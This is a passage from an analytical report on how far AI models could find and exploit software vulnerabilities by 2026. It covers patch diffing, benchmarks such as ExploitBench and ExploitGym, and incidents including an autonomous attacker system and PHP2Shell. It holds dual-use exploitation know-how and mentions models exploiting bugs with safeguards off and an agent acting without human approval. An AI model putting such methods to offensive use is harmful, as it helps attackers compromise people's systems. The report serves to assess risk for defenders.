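The first round covered 50 models of very mixed quality, including some sold on criminal forums. The second concentrated on strong performers and gave them better tools, so the difference between the rounds is not a clean measure of progress. Newer models have also appeared since.

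Forescout then ran a test closer to a real attack. It gave the models an old version of OpenNDS, software that routers and Wi-Fi access points use to show visitors a login page. The researchers already knew it had serious bugs and removed some of the easier ones. They asked each model five times to find a bug that would let an attacker run code remotely.

Three of the eight models found one at least once. Opus 4.6 did so in three of its five runs, and one of its findings was a new bug that Forescout's researchers had missed. Four models reported only false bugs in all five runs. An attacker who relied on one of those models would have wasted time on flaws that did not exist or could not be exploited.

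With more elaborate tools, Forescout found another three new vulnerabilities in the latest version of OpenNDS. One automated system raised 72 alerts and discarded 66 of them, and a separate AI agent rejected four of the remaining six after testing them on a running copy. Two of the four new vulnerabilities found across the whole project were command injection bugs, which memory protections would not have stopped.

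Forescout has a commercial interest in these results. It sells security products, including an AI system, and uses the findings to urge organisations to monitor all their connected devices. This is little reason to doubt its reports of whether a practice exploit worked. But Forescout also concludes that the best models make this work accessible to inexperienced attackers, and its evidence for that is indirect, because its own researchers ran the tests, using prompts designed to imitate a beginner.

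### Getting from a firmware bug to a device

An attacker looking for new bugs in a device usually needs a copy of its firmware. Many manufacturers publish theirs, but Yu and colleagues could not unpack 41 percent of the images they downloaded. Some were encrypted or did not use Linux, and their tools did not recognise the contents of others.

The attacker then has to check whether a suspected bug is real. Researchers can test ordinary software by running it, but Bajaj and colleagues found that firmware needed either a physical device or an emulator, a program that imitates one. Emulators can take a lot of work to set up. In one of the team's tests, an AI agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, a tool that records wireless traffic. The recordings showed that an encryption flaw the agent had reported was not real, because the device never used the relevant code.

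Devices also use different processors, and an exploit written for one type will not normally run on another. Code reuse makes this less of an obstacle. Yu and colleagues found some identical program files in products from as many as ten suppliers, so one bug can affect many brands. An attacker may still have to adjust the exploit for each model, because memory addresses change when manufacturers build the software differently.

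Many devices are also hard to reach. A home camera usually sits behind a router that blocks unexpected connections from the internet, and a factory controller may be on a separate network. An attacker first has to get past the router or network separation, or trick someone inside into running malicious code. Routers and firewalls are more attractive targets partly because they connect directly to the internet.

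Attackers who want to compromise large numbers of devices often don't need a new bug. The five routers Forescout examined had an average of 161 known vulnerabilities in their most common components, although not all would be exploitable in practice. Attackers can also try manufacturers' default passwords. Forescout found fewer of these than in the past, which should make bugs somewhat more valuable.

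Attackers can combine such easy targets into botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices under common control. Mirai first spread in 2016 by trying default passwords on cameras and routers, and its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. Other criminals have built on its published code ever since. Forescout runs decoy systems to study attackers, and it frequently sees them install versions of Mirai through a bug in a TP-Link router's web interface that was disclosed in 2023.

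In February 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of hundreds of routers infected with Moobot, a descendant of Mirai. Criminals had built the network by logging in with default administrator passwords, so they did not need to find a bug. Russian military intelligence had later taken it over for spying.

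## Known bugs on systems that have not been patched

An attacker using an N-day against an unpatched system doesn't need AI to discover the bug, but may still need help working out what the bug was and writing an exploit for it. Unpatched systems therefore don't fit the soft-target argument well, even though they are an obvious example of soft targets.

How much AI adds depends on whether the system's mitigations cover the flaw and how long the system would have stayed unpatched anyway.

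### How a patch gives away the bug

When a software maker releases a patch, it also reveals what the patch fixes. Attackers can find the fix by comparing the old version of the program with the new one, a technique called patch comparison or patch diffing. In the image program that copied as much data as a file specified, the patch adds a line that checks the size first. Anyone who spots that line can infer that the old version had no such check, and that an image with a false size would trigger the bug.

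Real patches are messier because one update may mix a security fix with many unrelated changes, and the changed line may be far from anything an outsider can control. Attackers can read the changes to an open-source program in its source code, but for Windows and other closed products they have only the compiled program. A decompiler can reconstruct something like the source code from it, but without the descriptive names the programmers gave each part.

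Exploiting a known bug used to be slow, and few people could do it. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in network equipment, took about two weeks. Defenders could use that time to install the fix.

Sometimes users can't patch right away. Firefox's programmers work in public, so a fix appears in the browser's source code before it reaches users. For the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median wait was 19 days, during which attackers could read the fix.

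### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published tests of how well Claude models could turn patches into exploits. The first test used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. Each model received the code changes, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. The researchers removed the test Firefox's maintainers had written for each fix, because such a test can show how to trigger the bug.

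A model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, which proved it had hit the right bug. Then, starting from a working crash, it had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript has no permission to open, which it could do only by running its own code.

The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft patched in January and February 2026, after every model's training data ended. Each flaw could let someone with a restricted account take full control of the machine. The models had no source code. They worked from the compiled files before and after the patch, a decompiled version of the old file, a list of changed functions, and Microsoft's short public notice about each flaw.

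| Test | Result | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine, 18 patches | Crash | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox engine, 18 patches | Working exploit | 8 | 2 |
| Windows kernel, 21 patches | Crash | 18 | 15 |
| Windows kernel, 21 patches | Full control of the machine | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes, its first exploit in just under an hour, and all eight exploits within about 12 hours. An attacker with the model could have had the first exploit 18 days before Mozilla released the fixed version of Firefox. On Windows, the model produced its first crash in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours.

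The two models were similarly good at crashing programs but differed greatly in their ability to exploit them. Opus 4.8 located and triggered most of the bugs in both tests. In several of its Windows attempts, it could read and write kernel memory at will and had found a leak that defeated memory randomisation, but it never combined them into a working exploit. An attacker relying on it would have gained little more than the ability to crash a machine they could already log in to.

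Mythos Preview's 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200, or roughly $120 each. Its eight full takeovers cost about $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. On well-protected software, then, understanding the bug cost much less than turning it into a takeover, which is also evidence against the claim that discovery is enough.

### Unpatched but not unprotected

These targets were soft in only one of the three senses, in that they had not been patched. The Windows exploits still had to get past the kernel's mitigations. So, unlike the FreeBSD exploit, Mythos Preview's eight takeovers are evidence about writing exploits against protected software.

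The Firefox result is weaker in this respect because the researchers tested the JavaScript engine as a standalone program, so the models did not have to escape the browser's sandbox. An attacker might be able to escape it through a Windows kernel flaw, but Xiao and colleagues did not test the two together, and a sandbox may block access to a flaw that an ordinary account can reach.

The Windows flaws all require the attacker to be running programs on the machine already, so they help with a later stage of an attack and not with getting in. The tests also did not cover finding victims, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection.

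Xiao and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that one person could turn a month of patches into working exploits in an afternoon, with "no specialized expertise". More than half of the patches in each test never led to an exploit, the eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and the reported times are for the fastest of three attempts at each bug. The researchers also set up the test machines and ran the decompiler in advance. Still, an attacker may need only one working exploit.

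Each model attempted each of the 18 Firefox bugs 50 times. At the crashing stage, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the bugs on every attempt, and Opus 4.8 did so for one.

Access to the best model was restricted when the study appeared. Anthropic's public models could write a few of the exploits, but only with their safeguards turned off. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* adds that other companies' models and open-source models probably have similar abilities. An attacker can run an open model without its maker's safeguards, so how many people could do this work depends heavily on how quickly open models catch up at exploitation, where Opus 4.8 fell short.

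### The exploit_agent server

Attackers have begun to automate the same process. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2026 that it had found a system it named exploit_agent on a server the operators had left exposed. The system connected several AI models, some commercial and some running on the attackers' own machines. It monitored popular web applications for security updates and compared the code before and after each one. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote and ran an exploit without human approval.

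Two months earlier, Google had not seen anyone use a fully automatic attack system against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Google thinks attackers may be able to use AI more efficiently on patches than on hunting for zero-days, because a patch limits how much material the model has to search.

The server also held data stolen from victims, much of which appeared to come from French websites in media, entertainment and education. It had scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, which are hidden pages that let an attacker run commands on a website's server. One script deleted webshells left by rival attackers. The code comments were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

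The find is good evidence that somebody built such a system and aimed it at real sites, but weaker evidence of how well it worked. Otto gives no victim count or success rate, and the password-guessing scripts could account for some of the stolen data. Google also says that automated systems of this kind leave a noisy trail, which makes them easier to detect.

Exploit_agent's targets were softer than Anthropic's. An excerpt published by Google and described in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) shows the system examining the access controls of a plugin for WordPress, the website software. If a patch adds a missing permission check, comparing the code before and after reveals almost the whole attack, since the attacker only has to send the request that the new check forbids. A model that is as good as Opus 4.8 at understanding bugs, and no better at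 defeating mitigations, might do well against such targets.

The same goes for two flaws in PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printers. One let a visitor skip the login and the other let an attacker load code onto the server, so attackers did not have to defeat memory protections. Attackers were already using the pair as zero-days in late August 2026. Within a day of the public disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and Riley reports that the attackers are believed to have used language models to build their exploits. In one case, they went from their first foothold to control of the organisation's whole Windows network within minutes.

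PaperCut is better evidence about harm than exploit_agent because there is a rough count of its victims. AI's contribution is less clear, because someone had a working exploit before the disclosure, and a flaw that needs no bypass might have been quick to exploit by hand too.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. The pair soon became known as PHP2Shell. In theory, the flaws gave attackers a much bigger opportunity than PaperCut had. The next day, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million exposed PHP services running affected versions and about 1 million running a fixed one.

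Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers found the bugs in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of PHP's maintainers had known about the problem. For two years, discovery alone was not enough to get the bugs fixed. Then, in 2026, the security firm Calif wrote working exploits with help from AI.

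Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempts by attackers to use the flaws, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said on October 22 that none had worked so far. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days of the fixes, but Google judged that most of them did not work and were probably written by AI.

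The main obstacle was memory randomisation. The PHP flaws corrupt memory, and the public exploits worked only in laboratory settings or on servers with unusual configurations. In Greig's *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (2026), Spencer McIntyre of the security firm VulnCheck says that his team built a way around randomisation, but that this was "far from trivial" and he knew of no other public or commercial exploit that could do it. Marcus Hutchins, another security expert, told Greig that randomisation would not stop a determined attacker from breaking into a particular server but made it harder to attack servers in bulk.

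That prediction held up well over the following week. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) reports that the monitoring company GreyNoise saw six successful uses of the flaws, and that the security firm Dream uncovered a more serious campaign. In that campaign, a suspected Chinese group had broken into firewalls, some on networks affiliated with the US government. The group had written its own version of the PHP exploit for that make of firewall, with separate settings for different software versions. The exploit still did not give the group full control, so it added a second one for a flaw in Linux.

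Attackers rooted 24 or 25 machines, according to news reports. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) calls the exploit chain AI-assisted, but that leaves AI's share of the work unclear. The firewalls seem to have been running an outdated operating system (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*). Attackers also used the PHP flaws to reach password data at a European government body, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) mentions signs of AI agents at work there.

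Meanwhile, the ordinary websites that people had worried about got through the first weeks fairly well. As of October 30, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, knew of no WordPress site compromised this way. Whittaker wrote the same day that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". By December, the reporter Alissa Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted.

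One likely reason for the difference is that firewalls of the same model run nearly identical software, so a group can tailor an exploit to one and use it on the rest, while websites run on servers that their owners have set up in many different ways. But the difficulty of exploiting the bugs may not be the only reason there were no mass attacks, because some site owners patched quickly and Constantin reports that Japanese banks went offline.

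PHP was also only partly an N-day case. According to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), the first attempts came on October 17, four days before the fixes, so those attackers could not have been working from the official patch.

PaperCut had far fewer exposed servers than PHP, but attackers got into hundreds of organisations through PaperCut within days. Tens of millions of PHP servers lacked the fix, but few successful attacks became public, and most of those were careful. Both sets of targets were unpatched, but only the PHP flaws needed a bypass.

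### What a faster exploit is worth

Anthropic's study and Google's report both emphasise speed, and it is possible to work out roughly how much speed matters. Suppose owners fix half of the remaining unpatched systems every *h* days. Then *T* days after the fix comes out, the share still unpatched is

2^(−*T*/*h*)

An exploit that is ready on day *T* can reach at most the share of systems still unpatched that day. Based on Mandiant's numbers, a slow human exploit takes roughly a month. Mythos Preview needed about half a day for its eight Firefox exploits. The table shows how many of 1,000 systems would still be unpatched in each case.

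| Time for owners to fix half of the remaining systems | Unpatched on day 30 | Unpatched after half a day | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 51 | 952 | about 19 times |
| 30 days | 500 | 989 | about 2 times |
| 90 days | 794 | 996 | about 1.3 times |
| Never fixed | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |

Developing exploits quickly matters most against organisations that patch quickly. Xiao and colleagues give the example of Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, which typically gets a patch to 90 percent of a company's enrolled machines within seven days. If the rest followed at the same rate, an exploit ready a month after the patch would work on about one machine in 20,000, while one ready in half a day would work on nearly all of them. Such companies used to be safe from most N-days, but a fast exploit makes them vulnerable for several days after each patch.

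Speed helps attackers least against the softest targets. A router that nobody will update is as vulnerable on day 30 as on day one. A faster attacker can start a month sooner, but if the router stays in use for five years, that lengthens the period of danger by less than 2 percent.

Attackers already succeed against unpatched systems with old methods. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), a warning issued jointly with agencies from several countries, lists eight vulnerabilities that hackers linked to the Chinese government were exploiting. The newest dates from 2023, and four are from 2016 or earlier. AI's ability to write exploits in an hour adds little risk for anyone still exposed to a flaw from 2014.

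Most real populations mix well-maintained systems with neglected ones. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 systems, half belong to owners who patch half of their remaining vulnerable systems every week, and the other half are never patched. An exploit used a month after the patch is released reaches 526 systems, while one used after half a day reaches 976. All 450 of the additional systems are in the well-maintained half, but a forecaster who heard only that exposure had nearly doubled might not realise that.

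The PHP figures provide a rough check on which row of the table is realistic. On the day after the fixes, about one exposed service in 42 ran a fixed version. At that rate, owners would have needed about a month to fix half of them. The first day of an emergency is a poor guide to later weeks, but the estimate suggests that the 30-day row is not unreasonable for web servers.

The formula overestimates how many systems an attacker would compromise, for two reasons. It counts every system the attacker could reach with a working exploit, though some will be behind other defences or escape notice. It also assumes that owners patch no faster when exploits arrive sooner. Faisal reports that Google now puts the realistic time for patching systems exposed to the internet at about 24 hours. If owners fixed half of the remaining systems every day, only about 6 percent would still be unpatched when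 a campaign started on day four, as the PaperCut one did. An attacker would then have to choose and reach victims quickly, as well as write the exploit quickly.

### What a cheaper exploit is worth

Xiao and colleagues expect industrial controllers, medical devices and connected household devices to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper. Lower cost could be the reason, but the table shows that speed can't be, because many of these devices go without updates for years.

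A device can have a publicly known bug for years without anyone writing an exploit for it. If an exploit takes an expert several weeks to write, the expert will choose a more popular target than an obscure brand of industrial router. The cellular routers that Forescout examined had many known bugs. If an exploit costs around $2,000 instead of requiring weeks of scarce labour, more of those bugs become worth exploiting. On a device that nobody patches, the exploit then keeps working until the owner throws the device away.

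Microsoft's forecasts suggest how many bugs attackers may have been leaving alone. The company had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control of the machine with one that Microsoft had put in the lowest category. Defenders use such ratings to decide what to patch first, so if AI makes the neglected bugs usable, some organisations have been patching in the wrong order.

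Low cost also makes it easier to adapt an exploit to other device models and firmware versions. An AI agent could do much of that repetitive work. This might matter more for botnets than for spying, since a botnet's operator wants to infect as many kinds of device as possible.

The $2,000 figure may overstate how much AI helps attackers. It covers only the charge for using the model, not the time of the people who set up the tests. It also comes from tests on Windows, where researchers can start a fresh copy of the system whenever they like, while testing firmware often requires an emulator or the physical device. And a cheaper exploit is worth almost nothing where a working one has been public for years, as with the TP-Link router bug that Mirai's descendants use.

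AI bug discovery affects unpatched systems indirectly. When defenders use AI to find and fix more bugs, they also publish more patches, which attackers can compare with the old code to find the flaws. Faisal reports, citing Google, that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Organisations that install every fix within a day or two benefit, because attackers can no longer use bugs against them that they might otherwise have found themselves. But those that install fixes once a year face more published flaws than before, and attackers can now turn some of them into exploits for a few thousand dollars.

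## What it takes to defeat hardened targets, and how far AI has got

By September 2026, the strongest AI systems had, in tests, found and exploited new bugs in widely used, well-defended software. Most attackers do not have those systems, so it matters how capable weaker models have become.

Researchers usually test exploitation separately from discovery. They give a model a known bug in an old version of a program and see what the model can do with it. The target is unpatched but can still have its protections switched on, as in Anthropic's Windows tests.

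### From a bug to control of a browser tab

ExploitBench, in which Lee and Brumley split exploitation into 16 abilities, covers 41 bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the protections on. The model gets the source code, a short description of the bug, and the patch that fixed it, but no input that triggers the bug. It has three attempts at each bug, each with up to 300 turns. A turn is one round of thinking and one action.

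A model can reach the faulty code by doing little more than reading the patch. Triggering the bug is harder, because the model has to work out the unusual conditions in which the code goes wrong. Some V8 bugs rarely cause a crash. V8 translates parts of a web page's program into faster machine code, and a mistake in that translation can produce wrong instructions without visible damage.

The model then has to turn accidental damage into something it can control. For example, a bug might make the engine treat an ordinary number as the location of an object. An attacker who can choose that number can choose which memory the engine reads or changes. At this stage, the attacker can reach only the isolated area of memory where the engine keeps a page's data.

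To redirect the program to their own code, an attacker must get past the fence, usually by finding a route through another part of the engine, and must also defeat memory randomisation.

The benchmark checks each ability automatically. To test whether an exploit can read memory, it hides a random number in a random place and has the exploit fetch it. The exploit must succeed in three rounds, with memory arranged differently each time, so one lucky guess is not enough.

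The table shows how many of the 41 bugs each model took to each stage in the main test.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Controlled memory inside the fence | Got outside the fence | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
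| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publicly available models mostly failed to get past the fence, though GPT-5.5 did manage to run its own code using one bug when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool. More turns would probably not have helped the others much, since they often stalled with many turns left. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with selected partners, typically controlled memory inside the fence by turn 60 and needed 110 to 200 turns to finish.

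Some of its exploits were also very good. Cheng and colleagues describe one that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits for the same bug depended on chance. Reliability matters to attackers because they may get only one try. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed the approach this one used and dismissed it as too complex.

Cheng and colleagues compare running code in V8 to controlling a single browser tab. To control the victim's computer, an attacker must also escape another sandbox that Chrome puts around the tab. ExploitBench does not test whether a model can do this.

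### Results with the protections off and on

ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, is much larger, with 898 bugs, of which 520 are in ordinary programs and code libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model starts further along than in ExploitBench, with an input that already triggers the bug. It has two hours to write an exploit that reads a secret it could reach only by running its own code.

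Wang and colleagues ran the main test with protections off. They then switched on protections such as memory randomisation and the V8 sandbox, and had each model retry the tasks it had solved. In the table, the first number is the result without protections and the second is the result with them.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
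| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

The protections stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's exploits, 83 percent of GPT-5.5's and all of those from the four weakest models. A model's score with protections off is therefore a poor guide to what it can do against a hardened target, but it is more relevant to routers and cameras, which often lack these protections.

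GPT-5.4 turned a V8 bug that crashed only a test version of the engine into an exploit that ran its own code on the normal version. But the exploit failed when memory randomisation and the sandboxes were on.

The kernel was the hardest of the three groups. Everything running on the machine shares the kernel's memory, so an attacker can't easily predict its layout. Many kernel bugs are also race conditions, which require two operations to overlap with precise timing. A failed attempt may crash the whole machine and leave few clues about what went wrong.

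Scores on two tests can differ a lot even when both have protections on. Mythos Preview managed to run its own code by exploiting 44 percent of the V8 bugs in ExploitBench, but only 9 percent of those in ExploitGym. Epoch AI notes that ExploitBench uses bugs that experts know or strongly suspect are exploitable. ExploitGym does not screen for this, and its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60 to 70 percent of its bugs would let an attacker run code, even with protections off. ExploitBench also gives models the patch and three attempts, while ExploitGym gives them one attempt and no patch.

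The ExploitGym scores may also understate what an attacker could achieve. In a longer test, Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits after two hours, although Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. In the main test, GPT-5.5 obtained 210 secrets, but 90 didn't count because it had used a different bug from the one assigned, a distinction that wouldn't matter to an attacker.

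### The jump in exploitation in spring 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Two years before Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview in April 2026, the best models available could barely complete beginners' tasks. By February 2026, models could find many real bugs, but Cheng and colleagues say the strongest could barely write exploits, even with most defences disabled.

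Epoch AI tried to measure that jump in June 2026. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index, and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and tests too easy to show a difference.

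Epoch AI found it much harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was also a big advance in discovery. No benchmark for finding bugs in source code was difficult enough to compare the best models. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for bugs, and an older model might have found many of the same ones with the same funding.

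The program curl, which transfers data over the internet, is one of the most heavily audited codebases in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier AI systems had already found the bugs that Mythos Preview would have found in curl. That is plausible, but even a much better bug-finder would find few serious bugs if few were left. Curl still had some bugs, though. Lbath and colleagues report that in 2026 its maintainer described receiving a high volume of good reports, mostly about flaws of low or medium severity. The curl result is a weak guide to software that fewer people have checked, such as the firmware in a cheap router.

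Better exploitation can also improve discovery. A model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected bug is real, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview helped bug-hunters most with this checking. According to Lbath and colleagues, independent firms assessed 1,752 of Mythos Preview's findings and confirmed 90.6 percent of them.

### GPT-6 Astra on up-to-date software

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of the bugs in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug and instead used another V8 bug that it recalled.

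OpenAI therefore collected 20 serious V8 bugs that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39 percent on this newer set. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, reports around 12 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Memory probably explains some of Astra's drop from 100 to 39 percent, although the newer bugs may also be harder to exploit. While working on the newer bugs, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

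Astra scored 42.4 percent on an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 bugs, according to noze. If only about 65 percent of the bugs are exploitable, Astra exploited roughly two-thirds of the exploitable ones. The score isn't comparable with Mythos Preview's 157 successes, because OpenAI limited how much text Astra could produce instead of how long it could take. OpenAI also doesn't mention turning on the optional protections.

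OpenAI's tests that did not start from a known bug are stronger evidence about hardened targets. Its staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several new bugs and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The staff then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. According to OpenAI's announcement, the victim only had to open a web page file.

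In a similar test on a hardened operating system, Astra found new bugs and went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine within 12 hours. OpenAI also gave Astra 22 challenges based on software resembling parts of the company's own systems. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra solved 10 of the challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

The security company Irregular got more mixed results in its tests on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven in the top category. According to the system card, Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

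That seems to conflict with OpenAI's browser attack. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", which is hard to check because OpenAI has withheld its targets' names to protect their users. OpenAI also let a large group of agents work on one browser for 41 hours, which may be more effort than Irregular allowed for each challenge. The safest conclusion is that Astra can defeat some hardened targets with enough time, but not reliably.

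In Irregular's tests of separate skills, Astra succeeded in every attempt at vulnerability research and exploitation, but in only 52 percent of attempts at evading detection. So an organisation that watches its network closely could still catch an attacker whose exploit works.

### Android exploits for a few hundred dollars

*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) tested whether a publicly available model could exploit modern phones. Android is built on the Linux kernel, whose fixes become public long before they reach phones. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for Linux fixes that revealed a usable bug in Android.

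| Stage | Bugs remaining |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel vulnerabilities published from January 2024 to September 2026 | 10,301 |
| In code that an ordinary Android app might reach | 1,233 |
| Likely to corrupt or leak memory | 612 |
| Present in a suitable Android version and apparently reachable | 152 |
| Triggered from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Turned into a working exploit | 17 |

Each exploit had to start as an ordinary app, take full control of the phone and switch off the rules that limit what programs can do. Android's normal protections stayed on, and an automatic checker tested each app on a fresh virtual phone that the model could not access. The researchers gave the model no advice on how to exploit the bugs. They also adapted nine of the exploits to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, where 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

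The median successful exploit took 14.3 hours of the model's time and cost $321. Including failures and the initial screening, the cost was $1,692 per exploit. About 92 percent of the total went on developing exploits after the model had triggered the bugs. So exploitation was still much more expensive than understanding the bug, as in Anthropic's tests on Windows patches, but many criminals could afford it.

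The model could reuse its existing exploits cheaply. It adapted all 17 exploits to newer versions of the same kernel branch for a median of $12, and to a neighbouring branch for a median of $33.

Other people had already published exploits for 10 of the 38 bugs. The model succeeded on seven of those and on 10 of the other 28. It had no general web access, but it may have done better on the first group because it remembered published work from its training data. Another explanation is that people tend to write exploits for the bugs that are easiest to exploit.

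Someone who installed every update on the day it came out could still have been vulnerable to these known bugs. For the vulnerabilities the researchers could trace to a fix on Pixel phones, the median delay after the Linux fix was 181 days. Nearly two-thirds of the Pixel software releases they examined contained at least one of the 17 bugs after it had become public. An attacker can therefore sometimes get past all the current protections on phones like these without finding a new bug.

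The exploits all start with a malicious app already on the phone, so an attacker still has to persuade the victim to install one or use a different bug to get in.

### Why an expert had to help with a Linux exploit

The Linux bug that Claude Opus 4.6 could not exploit without help came from Bajaj and colleagues' attempt to win a prize in kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for Linux kernel exploits. The bug, a race condition that had gone unnoticed for more than four years, made the kernel free the same memory twice. The agent worked out the cause within several hours of seeing the crash.

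Exploiting the bug was much harder. The kernel detected the second release immediately and stopped the program before the attacker could use the memory. Bajaj and colleagues let the agent try to solve this for two days. A human expert then realised that an unrelated part of the kernel's networking code could delay the second release. The expert also had to explain which kinds of data could take the place of the released memory, because the agent kept trying well-known techniques that didn't fit. After that, the agent completed the exploit and the team won $10,000.

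The researchers conclude that complex bugs in a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps. Their paper appeared in October 2026, but the model they used, Opus 4.6, dates from February, and Linux's developers fixed the bug in March. It is not surprising that the model needed help, because in ExploitGym it exploited one kernel bug with protections off and none with them on. GPT-5.5 later exploited eight with protections on.

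The type of bug also matters. Race conditions caused trouble for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Android study too. It sometimes built an attack that worked only when a debugging tool paused the kernel at the right moment, and its budget ran out before it could make the attack work without the tool. Even a strong model may need an expert's help with bugs like these.

Attackers often don't care which bug they use, however. Suppose a model can exploit a share *p* of the real, reachable bugs in a target, and the attacker has *n* of them. If success on one bug does not affect the chance of success on another, the chance that at least one works is

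1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited about 9 percent of the V8 bugs in ExploitGym. At that rate, an attacker with 10 bugs would have a 62 percent chance of exploiting at least one, and an attacker with 30 would have a 94 percent chance. Those chances would be lower if the model kept failing for the same reason, such as being unable to cross the sandbox.

Finding more bugs can therefore make up for limited skill at exploitation, but only if the model has some skill. Opus 4.6 had no successes in ExploitGym with protections on. If its true success rate is close to zero, even a hundred bugs would help it little against a hardened target.

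This helps explain how OpenAI's browser attack and the kernelCTF result can be consistent. Astra was a much newer model and could use any of the bugs it found in the browser, while Opus 4.6 had to exploit one particular race condition.

### Who can exploit the bugs they find

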